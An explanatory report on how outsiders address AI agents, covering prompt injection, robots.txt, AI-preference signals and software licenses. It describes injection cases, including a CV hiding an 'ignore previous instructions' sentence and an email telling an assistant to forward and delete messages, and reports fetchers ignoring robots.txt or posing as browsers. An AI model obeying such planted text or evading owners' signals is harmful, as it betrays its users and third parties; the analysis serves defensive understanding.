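# How Third Parties Can Legitimately Give Instructions to AI Agents

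## What it means for an outsider to instruct an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task for someone by using tools, for example to browse the web, edit files or run commands. As it works, it reads a lot of text from people and organizations it does not work for, such as website owners, software projects and the makers of its tools. Some of them now write directly for the agent. The software firm Evil Martians does this on its blog. *Making your site visible to LLMs and AI agents* (Klubochkina and Turner, 2026), a post there, has a line near the top that begins "If you are an AI agent, LLM, or automated tool" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system at the core of most agents). The line then gives the address of a clean copy of the page in Markdown, a plain-text format with light markup.

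An agent has an ordinary reason to use that line. The web version of the post includes menus, banners and tracking code, most of which a Markdown copy can leave out, so an agent answering a question about the post might do well to fetch the copy. The person who asked would be unlikely to object. But a stranger wrote the line, and it is not meant for human visitors. Evil Martians' *Make a website visible to LLMs*, a set of instructions that coding agents can apply to other websites, has them hide such a pointer from both the screen and the screen readers that blind visitors use.

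An attacker might hide text in the same way. In a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025) describes a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden sentence telling the recruiter's AI system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The applicant's sentence and the firm's pointer are very similar in form, but they differ in whose purposes they serve. An agent can miss this difference because of how text reaches it.

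### How outside text reaches the model

A language model takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces more text, so it needs a tool to open a web page. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, defines a tool as a program that the model can call to do a specific job, such as retrieving a page. Suppose a user asks an agent which techniques the Evil Martians post recommends. The application that runs the agent gives the model its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's question. The model writes a call to the browsing tool, which fetches the page. The application then adds the page's text to the conversation and runs the model again. The model may now answer or call another tool, perhaps to fetch the Markdown copy. This repeats until the model ends its turn.

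Text that a tool returns in this way is tool output. Web pages are only one source of it, and outside text can also reach an agent by other routes. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents against manipulation, also lists tool descriptions, stored memories, installed skill packages and messages from other agents. The agent can use any of this text as evidence for its next decision.

A principal is someone an agent works for and takes instructions from. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, lists three: the company that develops the model, the business or individual that builds something on it, and the user. A third party is anyone else whose text or property the agent encounters. These roles depend on the job. Evil Martians is a third party when somebody else's agent reads its blog, but a principal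 when its own staff use an agent.

The application converts everything, from the standing instructions to the fetched page, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It places them in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of how to detect planted instructions, explains that these tokens form a single sequence and that the same layers of the model process all of it. The model has no hard boundary between instructions and data. David C says that inside the model there is only ever the "next token", which the model predicts from the text so far.

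Applications label the text they send to a model. In OpenAI's format, every message has a role, such as user or tool, and the application sets that role, so a web page cannot simply give itself the user role. Developers train models to give weight to these labels, which makes a model likely to respect them but does not guarantee it. The labels are also coarse. The tool label indicates that a program returned the text, but not who wrote it, and one fetched page can contain the words of the site's owner, a commenter and an advertiser.

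### Forged tones on the telephone

Telephone engineers ran into a similar problem decades ago. American long-distance exchanges controlled calls with audible tones, sent down the same lines as the voices. A tone of 2,600 hertz marked a line as idle. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, notes that only the operator's own equipment should have produced this tone, but the network reacted to it whoever made it. In the 1960s a toy whistle that came free with a breakfast cereal happened to have the right pitch. When a caller played the tone into the handset, the far exchange acted as though the caller had hung up. The line stayed open, and the caller could then use further tones to place a new call without paying.

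AT&T sometimes changed its tones, made them more complicated or tried to keep them secret. According to security specialist Bruce Schneier's essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), none of this could stop this whole class of abuse, because commands and conversation shared a channel. A new system, standard from the 1980s, solved the problem by carrying commands on a separate channel that callers could not reach by whistling.

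Such a tone is an in-band signal, meaning an instruction that travels in the same channel as ordinary content, so the receiver must tell the two apart. The Evil Martians line is also an in-band signal. The counterpart of the forged tone is prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in content an agent reads to make the agent act against its principals' wishes.

Nobody has yet found an equivalent of the telephone's separate channel for language models. Schneier on Security suggests that finding one is likely to be difficult because much of a model's usefulness comes from letting the data it reads change what it does. AT&T also had no reason to let its customers send control tones, whereas an agent's user often needs the agent to follow a stranger's written instructions. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to withstand injection, gives the example of a message telling the visitor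 to confirm by entering a code sent to their inbox. An agent that ignored every instruction in tool output would get stuck there, which the paper also counts as a failure.

The wording of a message also doesn't settle whether it is an attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test with pairs of emails that shared the same businesslike body and differed in one clause. Neither version used giveaway phrases such as "ignore all instructions". Prompt Guard 2, a program built to detect injections, scored 0.59 at telling the versions apart from the emails alone, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result covers one detector and one set of emails, and the researchers built the pairs to be hard. Still, it fits the examples of the CV and the blog post. Whether a request is proper depends mostly on how well it fits the job the agent is doing and the standing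 of whoever makes it, and an email read by itself contains little evidence of either.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injections that stay close to the user's real task, states a workable principle: outside content can supply facts and guidance for the task, but instructions in it cannot by themselves authorize the agent to depart from what its principals asked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules are broadly consistent with this. The principle leaves many questions unanswered, because outsiders ask for very different things.

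### Informing, recommending, restraining, requesting

Some outside text, such as the pointer to a Markdown copy, only gives an agent information. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a page of the company's documentation for software developers, starts with a similar note that adding ".md" to a page's address returns a Markdown version. An agent can treat such a statement like any other claim on a page, as something that may be useful and may be wrong. But acting on it can have side effects. The address in the Evil Martians line ends in a tag, "ref=hint", so an agent that fetches it also lets the firm know that the hint worked. That tag is harmless, but an attacker could ask an agent to fetch an address that includes private information, which would leak it.

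Other text gives advice on how to work. For example, a software project may keep a file of notes for coding agents, called AGENTS.md, which might include advice to run the tests before proposing a change. The user still decides what the agent should achieve, and the file describes how people work on the project. This usually suits everyone, since a user who wants the project to accept a change also wants it to pass the tests.

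A third party can also ask for restraint. A site owner might add a line to robots.txt, a file of rules for automated visitors, to signal that search engines may use the site's pages but AI companies should not train models on them. Requests like this don't fit easily into the usual picture of an agent. *RAISED* counts a run as a success if the user's request was fulfilled, which is a sensible measure for a study of injection but doesn't account for the site owner's wishes. An agent that honors a request for restraint may serve its user slightly worse, so the reason to honor it has to be something other than the user's task, such as the owner's rights or the user's own wish to behave decently.

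An outsider can also request an action, something that changes the world outside the conversation. Entering the confirmation code is one example. Schneier on Security gives another, in which an incoming email tells an AI assistant to forward the three most interesting recent messages to an attacker and then delete them. Entering the code completes what the user began, but forwarding the messages has nothing to do with any task the user set and cannot be undone.

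Real messages do not always fit into one of these categories. A note that recommends installing a project's software with a certain command is advice about method, but an agent that follows it runs a stranger's code on the user's machine. Information can also steer an agent without instructing it. *ARGUS* points out that many users leave decisions to the agent, such as when they ask it to pay a bill and let it work out which one. If the agent relies on a document that contains a false account number, it sends the money to the wrong account, even though the document gave no instruction. What an agent would do in response to a message is therefore a better guide to the message's risk than its grammar.

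### The same file from different hands

The source of a text can matter more than its content. In a user's own project, the user or a colleague wrote the AGENTS.md file, or at least accepted it, so an agent that follows it is following its principal. If the user copies a stranger's project from the internet and asks the agent to find out what it does, that project may also contain an AGENTS.md, in the same place and perhaps with the same sentences. The same tool opens the file and returns the text under the same label, but a third party wrote it.

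The stranger's file may still deserve attention, because a principal can delegate some authority to it. A user does this openly by asking the agent to prepare a contribution to the stranger's project "following their guidelines", or by implication when they ask for a contribution and assume it should meet the project's standards. This authority covers how the agent formats and tests its code, but not anything involving the user's email. A user who only wants to know what the project does delegates even less.

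Even when a user owns the project, an outside contributor may have edited its instruction file. Conversely, a principal's words can reach an agent through a channel that doesn't verify who wrote them. When an agent built on an OpenAI model reads OpenAI's documentation, the text comes from the model's developer, but it arrives as tool output, just as a forgery would. Users also paste strangers' emails into their own messages. An agent therefore needs evidence of who wrote a passage and whether a principal endorses it, and the file name and role label provide only part of that evidence.

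### Four questions for any channel

Outsiders can reach agents through several channels, some of them decades older than the agents, and the same four questions help compare them. One is who can write to the channel. Whoever controls a website controls a file at a fixed address on it, so the file's location is some evidence of its source. Placement in the body of a page is weaker evidence, because commenters and advertisers may write there too. The Evil Martians line is in the body, but above the article, where normally only the firm would put anything.

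A channel's scope, meaning the pages, files or actions its instructions apply to, also matters. The pointer covers a single blog post, which the firm is plainly entitled to speak for. If the same line also included instructions on how agents should handle their users' passwords, it would go beyond anything a website owner has a say in, and that alone would be a reason to distrust it.

Agents also need a way to interpret the absence of instructions. If a page has no pointer to another version, the agent reads the ordinary one. Other channels have stronger defaults, which conflict with each other. Crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, conventionally treat a missing robots.txt as permission to proceed. But when software has no license file, its author keeps the ordinary rights of copyright, so strangers have no general permission to reuse the code.

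Compliance with an outsider's instruction might come from a technical barrier, a law or contract, the way a developer trained the model, or just the usefulness of the advice. Evil Martians had only usefulness to rely on. The firm's *Which AI actually reads your site?* (2026) reports about 62,000 requests in September and October 2026 from agents fetching pages for a person, some 27,200 of them for the ordinary web version. No agent request has carried the tag from the hint since the count began in April. The firm concedes that the count would miss an agent that removed the tag before fetching. Some fetching tools may also discard hidden text before a model sees it. The firm has since moved the technique to its list of things that do not work, though the line is still on the page.

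Agents did get the Markdown by another route. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 36,691 of the requests and received Markdown on 88 percent of them, because it asks for that format in a header, a part of the web request that is separate from the text of the page. The server reads the header and sends the right version. For this narrow purpose, the web has long had something like the telephone's separate channel, and the model can use it without deciding whether to trust a stranger's sentence.

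## robots.txt as a voluntary rule for automated visitors

Website owners were using robots.txt to leave instructions for automated visitors three decades before Evil Martians wrote its line for AI agents. The file lists the parts of a site that such visitors should stay out of. According to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019), Martijn Koster devised it after crawlers overwhelmed his website. In *ANNOUNCE* (1994), a message to an online forum, Koster recommended the file to owners with large archives, temporary information or scripts that produced huge numbers of addresses, and to anyone else who didn't want robots. Most robots then in operation already used it, or their developers had promised to add it soon.

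Koster's *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* (1996) explains that the design goals for robots.txt ruled out special network protocols, platform-specific solutions and changes to clients or servers. A specially formatted file at a known address needed none of these. Most robot authors accepted the format on a mailing list in June 1994. The text they agreed on, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), describes the standard as "not enforced by anybody".

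The format stayed informal for more than 25 years, and developers interpreted it in somewhat different ways. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued a formal version as RFC 9309. Koster wrote it with three Google employees.

### How a crawler reads the file

A crawler first requests the file robots.txt at the top level of the site. The file is divided into groups, which start with one or more "User-agent" lines, each naming a crawler, followed by Allow and Disallow rules for parts of the site. "User-agent" is an old web term for any program that requests pages and has nothing to do with AI agents.

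*Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out how a crawler determines whether it may fetch a page. The crawler first looks for groups of rules with its own name, ignoring capitalization, and combines them if there are several. If it finds none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk. If that is missing too, no rules apply. The crawler then compares the page's address with the rules in its group. If several rules match, it follows the longest, and if an Allow and a Disallow rule are equally long, it follows the Allow rule. If no rule matches, it may fetch the page.

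Suppose a site has this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/2026/
```

Suppose ExampleBot is about to request /archive/2026/report.html. Both rules in its group match the start of that address. The Allow rule is 14 characters long and the Disallow rule is 9. The longer rule applies regardless of the order they are listed in, so ExampleBot may fetch the page. Only the Disallow rule matches /archive/2019/report.html, so ExampleBot should not fetch that page.

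ExampleBot may fetch everything in /drafts/, because a crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. An owner who wants to keep ExampleBot out of the drafts has to repeat the rule in ExampleBot's group.

The standard treats a missing file differently from an unreachable one. If the server returns an error saying the file is unavailable, such as a 404, the crawler may visit anything on the site. If the server or network fails, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. This makes sense because the site may have rules that the crawler cannot read during the failure. If the failure lasts a long time, such as 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing. The crawler may also keep a copy of the rules, normally for no more than 24 hours, so a change can take a day to take effect.

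A robots.txt file does not block access to a site. Koster and colleagues write, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." A server will normally send a disallowed page to any program that requests it. The file is also public, so an owner who lists a secret directory in it reveals that the directory exists. Owners who need to keep people out should use something like a password.

The format's narrowness has a security benefit. An ordinary program can interpret the file without a language model, and nobody can write "forward the user's email" as an Allow or Disallow rule. A hostile file read this way can do little worse than send a crawler to the wrong pages or keep it from the right ones. Koster and colleagues still advise developers to treat the file as untrusted content, for example by limiting how much of it their crawlers read.

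robots.txt works only if developers build a check for it into the software that fetches pages. If an agent's browsing tool doesn't check the file first, the model gets the page with no sign that the owner had asked automated visitors to stay away.

### Why crawlers complied

The people who wrote the robots had some reason to follow the format because they had helped agree on it. Following it also benefited them, since a crawler that entered one of Koster's scripts with endless addresses wasted crawling time as well as server time.

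Search engines had another reason to follow robots.txt, because they needed websites to allow their crawlers. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, describes the old relationship as "crawl in exchange for traffic", meaning that search engines copied pages and sent readers in return. Cloudflare estimated that in June 2025 Google fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it referred, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. These ratios may overstate the gap, because Cloudflare can miss visits that start in an app rather than a browser, and the company sells tools for controlling bots. Still, an imbalance this large would give website owners much less reason to allow AI crawlers.

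Many site owners have used robots.txt to set rules for AI crawlers. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025) reports that almost 21 percent of the 1,000 most popular websites had rules for GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, by July 2025. The practice is less common on the wider web. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that 13 percent of 668,523 sites had rules for AI crawlers in September 2026. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the press standards body IPTC, reports that 38 percent of the sites IPTC checks disallow GPTBot completely. The samples are too different to show a trend, but all of them include many owners who expect the file to have some effect.

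### How often AI companies' bots comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested that expectation at Duke University. They put four versions of robots.txt on one busy university site, each for two weeks. The first had almost no restrictions. The second included a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, which is common but not part of RFC 9309. The last two contained requests for most bots to stay within a single directory and to fetch nothing, respectively. Eight search-related bots were exempt from these last two sets of restrictions.

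The researchers then calculated the share of each bot's behavior that followed the rules. Under the complete ban, this was the share of its requests that were for robots.txt itself, which a bot may always fetch, so a bot that requested nothing else scored 1. Average compliance, weighted by traffic, fell as the rules became stricter, from 0.62 for the delay to 0.31 for the single directory and 0.26 for the complete ban.

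Companies' scores varied widely around the averages. Under the complete ban, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, OpenAI's GPTBot and Amazon's Amazonbot all scored 1. PerplexityBot, from the AI search company Perplexity, scored 0.20, Apple's Applebot 0.04 and ByteDance's Bytespider 0.03. GPTBot scored only 0.31 when it was still allowed to visit one directory. Programs that ran a browser without a screen, which scrapers often use as a disguise, scored only 0.01 under the complete ban.

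These results come from a single site, and the researchers could identify bots only by the names the bots gave. Violations by an impostor calling itself GPTBot would therefore count against OpenAI, and the researchers found signs that some bots did pose as others. In the test of the complete ban, 15 of the 47 bots never checked robots.txt.

ChatGPT-User is the most interesting case for agents because it fetches pages when a ChatGPT user needs them. In early 2025 it scored 0.13 for the single directory and 1 for the complete ban. At the time, OpenAI's documentation listed it among the programs that robots.txt governed. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI later removed it from that list. The good score may therefore no longer reflect its current behavior.

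A newer study suggests that it does not. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues set up two websites and asked AI services questions about their pages (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Each page address contained a tag for the service being tested, so the researchers could trace a request even if the program gave a false name. For 99.9 percent of its page requests, Anthropic's Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. ChatGPT-User never requested it. The fetcher of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, identified itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac, and the researchers could not trace any robots.txt request to it.

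Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honor robots.txt. This is a reasonable inference for OpenAI because its program never requested the file, although it could in principle have used a copy fetched by another OpenAI crawler. The evidence on xAI is weaker. The researchers could not add a tag to the fixed address of robots.txt, so a request from a program posing as a browser would have been hard to recognize. The study also does not show that Claude-User obeys a Disallow rule, because the test sites' robots.txt allowed everything and the researchers could only record which programs requested the file.

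### Browser or crawler?

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what kind of visitor an agent is. ChatGPT-User and Claude-User are user-triggered fetchers, programs that retrieve a page because a user asked for it. When Koster devised robots.txt, a person with a browser and a robot were easy to tell apart. A fetcher is a program, but a person is waiting for the result. Chen and colleagues cite Cloudflare figures showing that fetches in response to questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold during 2025.

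OpenAI says in its documentation that site owners can use robots.txt to control GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler. For ChatGPT-User, it says "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a user starts the action. The wording was the same at the start of November 2026, according to a summary by Search Engine World. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic commits in its documentation to having all its bots respect robots.txt, with no exception for fetches started by a user.

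Google and Perplexity take the same position as OpenAI. In 2025, both companies' documentation said that their user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt because a user requested the page. A guide on nohackspod.pages.dev says the same of Google-Agent, one of Google's newer fetchers. The guide is not a strong source, since it also says that OpenAI's fetcher respects robots.txt, which contradicts OpenAI. xAI's documentation does not state a position.

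The case for exempting AI assistants that open pages at a user's request begins with browsers, which nobody expects to check robots.txt. If a user could open a page in Chrome, it seems odd for them to lose that right by asking an assistant to open it and read it out. A screen reader is also software that processes a page for a person. The original complaint was about robots that worked through a whole site, and Koster and colleagues still give that as the reason for the rules. A fetcher that opens one page for one person doesn't cause that problem. Many Disallow rules are also older than AI assistants, so the people who wrote them can't have meant to keep assistants out.

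On the other side, RFC 9309 defines crawlers as "automated clients", which describes a fetcher well. A browser user receives the page as its owner designed it, including any advertising, whereas an assistant's user may see only a few sentences in an answer. The assistant's user often hasn't chosen the page either. Someone who asks an agent to research used bicycles may set off visits to dozens of sites they have never heard of. The argument from old rules doesn't apply when an owner has named ChatGPT-User in a Disallow rule, because the owner clearly meant that program.

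The way these services work also weakens the comparison with a browser. In tests through the companies' programming interfaces, Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page fetched for one customer to answer a question from another, which a browser does not normally do. The ChatGPT and Claude apps did the same across separate logins in all three trials. Copies could last about half an hour at OpenAI and a day or more at Anthropic and xAI. xAI's fetcher also typically sent six requests per question, and no service waited the ten seconds specified in a test server's error response before trying again. These request patterns matter because robots.txt began as a way to protect servers from overload.

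The case for treating a fetcher like a browser is good when a user supplies the address and the service discards the page after use. It weakens as the agent chooses more of the pages itself and the company reuses more of what it collects. A single exemption for everything "initiated by a user" covers both situations.

robots.txt gives little help to a site owner who wants to treat automated visitors differently according to their purpose. It cannot express a rule that an agent may visit on a person's behalf but not keep a copy, or that it may browse a shop but not buy. Some owners have turned to blocking instead. In July 2026 Cloudflare began sorting AI bots into Search, Agent and Training, where Agent means automation that acts in real time for a person. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* explains that customers can allow agents, block them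 everywhere or block them only on pages with advertising. Unlike robots.txt, blocking works without the visitor's cooperation, but it requires recognizing the visitor.

### Saying more than allow or disallow

A Disallow rule covers only whether a program may fetch a page, not what its operator may do with the page afterwards. Site owners have worked around this by writing separate rules for each company's search and training crawlers, so they must keep track of a growing list of crawler names. Several proposals would let owners state which uses they allow instead.

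In 2025 Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, an extra line in robots.txt that covers three uses of a site's content. "search" is for building a search index, "ai-input" for giving content to an AI model as it answers, and "ai-train" for training AI models. The site owner can set each one to yes or no, so an owner who wants search but not training would write "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no". Leaving out "ai-input" expresses no preference about that use, whereas under RFC 9309 a missing rule counts as permission to fetch.

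Cloudflare could spread the line quickly because it manages robots.txt for many of its customers, and it announced that it would add the line to those files (*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026). But it could not make the companies whose crawlers read those files obey the line. When the feature launched, Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews* said it was unclear whether Google or anyone else would comply. Cloudflare also took the idea to the IETF, but the IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) was a working draft set to expire in April 2026.

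The IETF had already set up a working group on the problem, AI Preferences, in January 2025. The group has split the work into two documents. Both were still drafts in late 2026, although the group had thought in June 2025 that the work was nearly finished, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines the uses that an owner can permit or refuse, and had reached its ninth version by September. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) covers how to connect a preference to a page. An owner could put "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" in robots.txt, or the server could send it in a header with the page. The header has an advantage for agents, because a fetcher that never opens robots.txt would still receive it.

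With a common vocabulary, owners would not have to learn what every crawler is for. However, *aipref update* acknowledges that the list of terms has to stay short and so cannot express every wish an owner might have.

While the group was still working, the large AI companies agreed on a smaller measure. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, that needs no new kind of line in robots.txt. Site owners write an ordinary group under an invented name, "__usage_ai-training", which stands for a purpose rather than a crawler, and add the usual Allow and Disallow rules. In the draft's example, a site disallows everything except its press kit, and the longest-match rule works as before.

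Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software discards robots.txt lines it doesn't recognize. The new name avoids this problem because the software can already read a group. The asterisk group doesn't count as a training preference, so no robots.txt file written before the proposal contains one. The signal doesn't stop anyone from fetching a page, so a company can still collect the page for another purpose and leave it out of training.

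*One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to support the robots.txt signal on the same day, and that an Anthropic engineer told an IETF mailing list that Anthropic had started building support. None of the first three companies honored the signal at the time of their announcements. Microsoft plans to start on 1 February 2027, and Google is aiming for early 2027. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* and calls the effort voluntary.

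The same line will also have different effects at different companies. Google will treat it as a refusal of Google-Extended, an existing setting that covers both training and grounding (supplying pages from Google's index to a model while it answers). If an owner refuses training, their pages may therefore also disappear from some Gemini answers. Microsoft will have a separate preference for grounding, which defaults to yes.

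*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) complains that the announcements left out how the signal relates to the IETF's unfinished work. Kelley's draft is an individual submission, which the IETF has not adopted as a standard. The draft also does little about visiting agents, since an agent that opens a page to answer a question is not training on it. The "ai-input" signal comes closer to covering that case, but the four companies have made no comparable public commitment to follow it.

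### Whether the law requires compliance

American copyright law prohibits circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a protected work. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, the publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt. A federal court dismissed the claim in December 2025. According to ScrapingBee's *Parsing TDMRep and AI.txt*, the court held that robots.txt does not control access and likened it to a "keep off the grass" sign. The standard written by Koster and his colleagues likewise says that robots.txt rules are not a form of access authorization.

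The ruling means only that ignoring robots.txt is not the same as circumventing an access control. It doesn't decide whether copyright law allowed OpenAI to copy the articles once it had them. A site's terms of use might also give its owner a contract claim. An owner who puts pages behind a login has a stronger argument about circumvention than one who relies on robots.txt alone.

The file has more legal weight in the European Union. EU copyright law permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the rights holder has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Providers can show that they comply through a code of practice published in July 2025, whose signatories promise to use crawlers that follow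 robots.txt and to honor other machine-readable reservations. According to ScrapingBee, the code had 23 signatories by July 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Since August 2026, a provider that breaches its duties under the AI Act has risked a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code is voluntary, and its robots.txt commitment applies to crawlers that gather training data. OpenAI can comply by having GPTBot follow robots.txt, even if ChatGPT-User opens pages without checking the file, as long as what ChatGPT-User collects isn't used for training.

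## License files and security.txt as sources of permission and proof

A robots.txt file has legal effect only where a law or a company's own promise gives it one. A software license has a stronger legal basis, because copyright law already forbids most of what the license allows. American law has treated programs as literary works since the 1980s, so anyone who wants to copy, change or distribute another person's code generally needs the owner's permission. Open-source projects give everyone that permission in a text file, usually named LICENSE or COPYING, at the top level of the repository, the folder that contains a project's code and change history.

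If code has no license file, copyright still prohibits copying it, whereas a missing robots.txt counts as permission to crawl. An agent can still read public code, and its user may have a defense such as fair use for copying a little of it. But an agent that assumed it could reuse whatever it could download would expose its user to an infringement claim.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a date reader to a product the user sells, and the agent finds suitable code in three public projects. The first has the permissive MIT license, so the agent may copy the code if it keeps the copyright notice and the license text. The second has the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft license, which lets people use, change and redistribute a program if they distribute derived works under the same terms. A user who wants to keep the product's code private should therefore avoid the GPL project.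 The third has no license, so the agent should leave its code alone or suggest that the user contact the owner.

### Enforcing a license that costs nothing

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, considered whether a copyright owner can enforce a free license even though the owner loses no sale when somebody ignores it. Robert Jacobsen managed an open-source group that wrote DecoderPro, a free program for setting up the chips that control model trains. The download included a COPYING file with the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company offered a competing commercial program and admitted that it had copied, changed and distributed parts of DecoderPro. Its version left out the authors' names, the copyright notices, the reference to the COPYING file, the source of the files and a description of the changes.

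Katzer argued that the license allowed the copying. Under American law, a copyright owner who grants a license of this kind can generally sue the user only for breach of contract, not for infringement. But if the license is limited in scope, a user who goes beyond that scope does infringe. The case therefore depended on whether the terms of the Artistic License were conditions, which limit the permission itself, or covenants, which are promises that accompany it. The trial court treated them as covenants and refused to order Katzer to stop. That would have left Jacobsen with very little, because both sides acknowledged that damages for breach of contract might be impossible to calculate.

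The appeals court disagreed because the license called its terms conditions and granted its rights "provided that" the user met them, the usual wording for a condition in California contract law. The court also rejected the argument that Jacobsen had no economic interest in code he gave away. Credit and a record of changes lead later users back to the original project, where they may help improve it. An owner can ask for these instead of a fee, and the court held that this choice is "entitled to no less legal recognition".

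The Federal Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether Jacobsen was likely to win, without finding that Katzer had infringed. The parties settled in 2010. The Federal Circuit's reasoning also relied heavily on the wording of one license, so a license that asks for credit without making permission depend on it may be weaker.

The decision gives license files an unusual standing among the texts an agent reads. A stranger wrote the file, and it reaches the model as tool output, yet the user can be liable for ignoring it. Its authority is narrow, though, because the conditions apply only to someone who wants to do what copyright would otherwise forbid, and a user who doesn't accept them can do without the code. Suppose a LICENSE file required AI agents to upload their users' settings to the project's maintainers. An agent that had opened the file only to find out what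 the project does would have no reason to obey. If the user wanted the code, the agent should show them the condition and let them decide.

### License names that software can read

A license can run to several pages of legal prose, and people often refer to licenses loosely. "The Artistic License", for example, could mean any of several versions. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, maintains a list that gives each version a short identifier, such as Artistic-1.0 or Artistic-2.0. A developer can then state the license of a single file in a comment at the top:

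```
SPDX-License-Identifier: Apache-2.0
```

An ordinary program can look up this identifier without interpreting any legal text. The identifier applies to one file at a time, so it also helps with projects that mix licenses. *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation Approach to Extracting Algorithmic Logic from Neural Networks* (2025) describes a project that collects code from many repositories and attaches an SPDX identifier to every piece. The developers also keep a ledger of each piece's license, origin, version and hash (a short fingerprint calculated from its contents). When they have to keep GPL code word for word, they store it separately and distribute it under the GPL.

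A license identifier records somebody's claim about the license, which may be wrong. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) cites a warning from the creators of the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, that people commonly republish copyrighted work online under an incorrect license. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes that automatic license detectors can also exclude acceptable code and let through unacceptable code. The BigCode project used one to reduce more than 102 terabytes of code to 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed material for training models.

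### What coding models do with licensed code

A person who copies code from a repository can see its license, but a language model may reproduce code from its training data without the license or the author's name. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that users could get GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to produce exact copies of copyrighted code without the required credit or license terms. Copilot also produced copyrighted code with the wrong author and license.

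*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses* (2025) compared code written by ChatGPT with existing copyleft code. In the worst case, 3.35 percent of the results potentially violated a copyleft license. The true share may be lower, because there are few sensible ways to write a short function and programmers can arrive at the same one independently. But when the researchers gave ChatGPT more context, its code became more similar to copyleft code in some cases. This could matter for agents, which often read much more of a project than a person would paste into a chat. The study is almost two years old, so its figure may not apply to current models.

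Developers have tried to recover the missing information after the code is generated. Copilot can search public code for matches to what it has just written. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* points out that this search may miss partial matches, and that it doesn't work for open-source development, where people expect the assistant to reproduce existing code. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents another tool for finding the likely origin and license of generated code. The system in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) searches the model's training data for the most similar snippets and shows the user who wrote them. It needs access to that data, which the makers of the leading commercial models do not publish.

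An agent can also rewrite code that it has just read. Programmers who want to replace copyleft code without keeping its license have traditionally used a clean room, in which one team writes a specification of the original and a second team, which never sees the original, writes a new program from the specification. An American court held in *Computer Associates v. Altai* that a rewrite produced this way did not infringe. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) argues that coding agents remove this separation, because the same agent can read the original and write the replacement.

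*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes version 7.0 of chardet, a library that detects a text file's character encoding, as the first high-profile case of AI-assisted relicensing of copyleft code. The paper leaves open whether the new license is legally valid.

Measuring how similar the two programs look cannot settle a case like this, because an agent can work directly from the original code and still change the names and structure until little of the wording remains. *Launder-Bench* (2026), which tests whether detectors can recognize repositories that agents have rewritten, warns that a low score does not establish independent authorship or justify disregarding the source license. A log of the files the agent opened would be better evidence of whether it worked independently.

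### License terms for web pages

Copyright also covers the text and pictures on websites, but site owners usually write their terms in prose that crawlers do not interpret. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is an attempt to make these terms machine-readable. A site owner writes them in an XML file and adds a "License" line to robots.txt with the file's address. Version 1.0 dates from December 2025, according to squirrelscan's *RSL License*, a help page for a website-checking tool.

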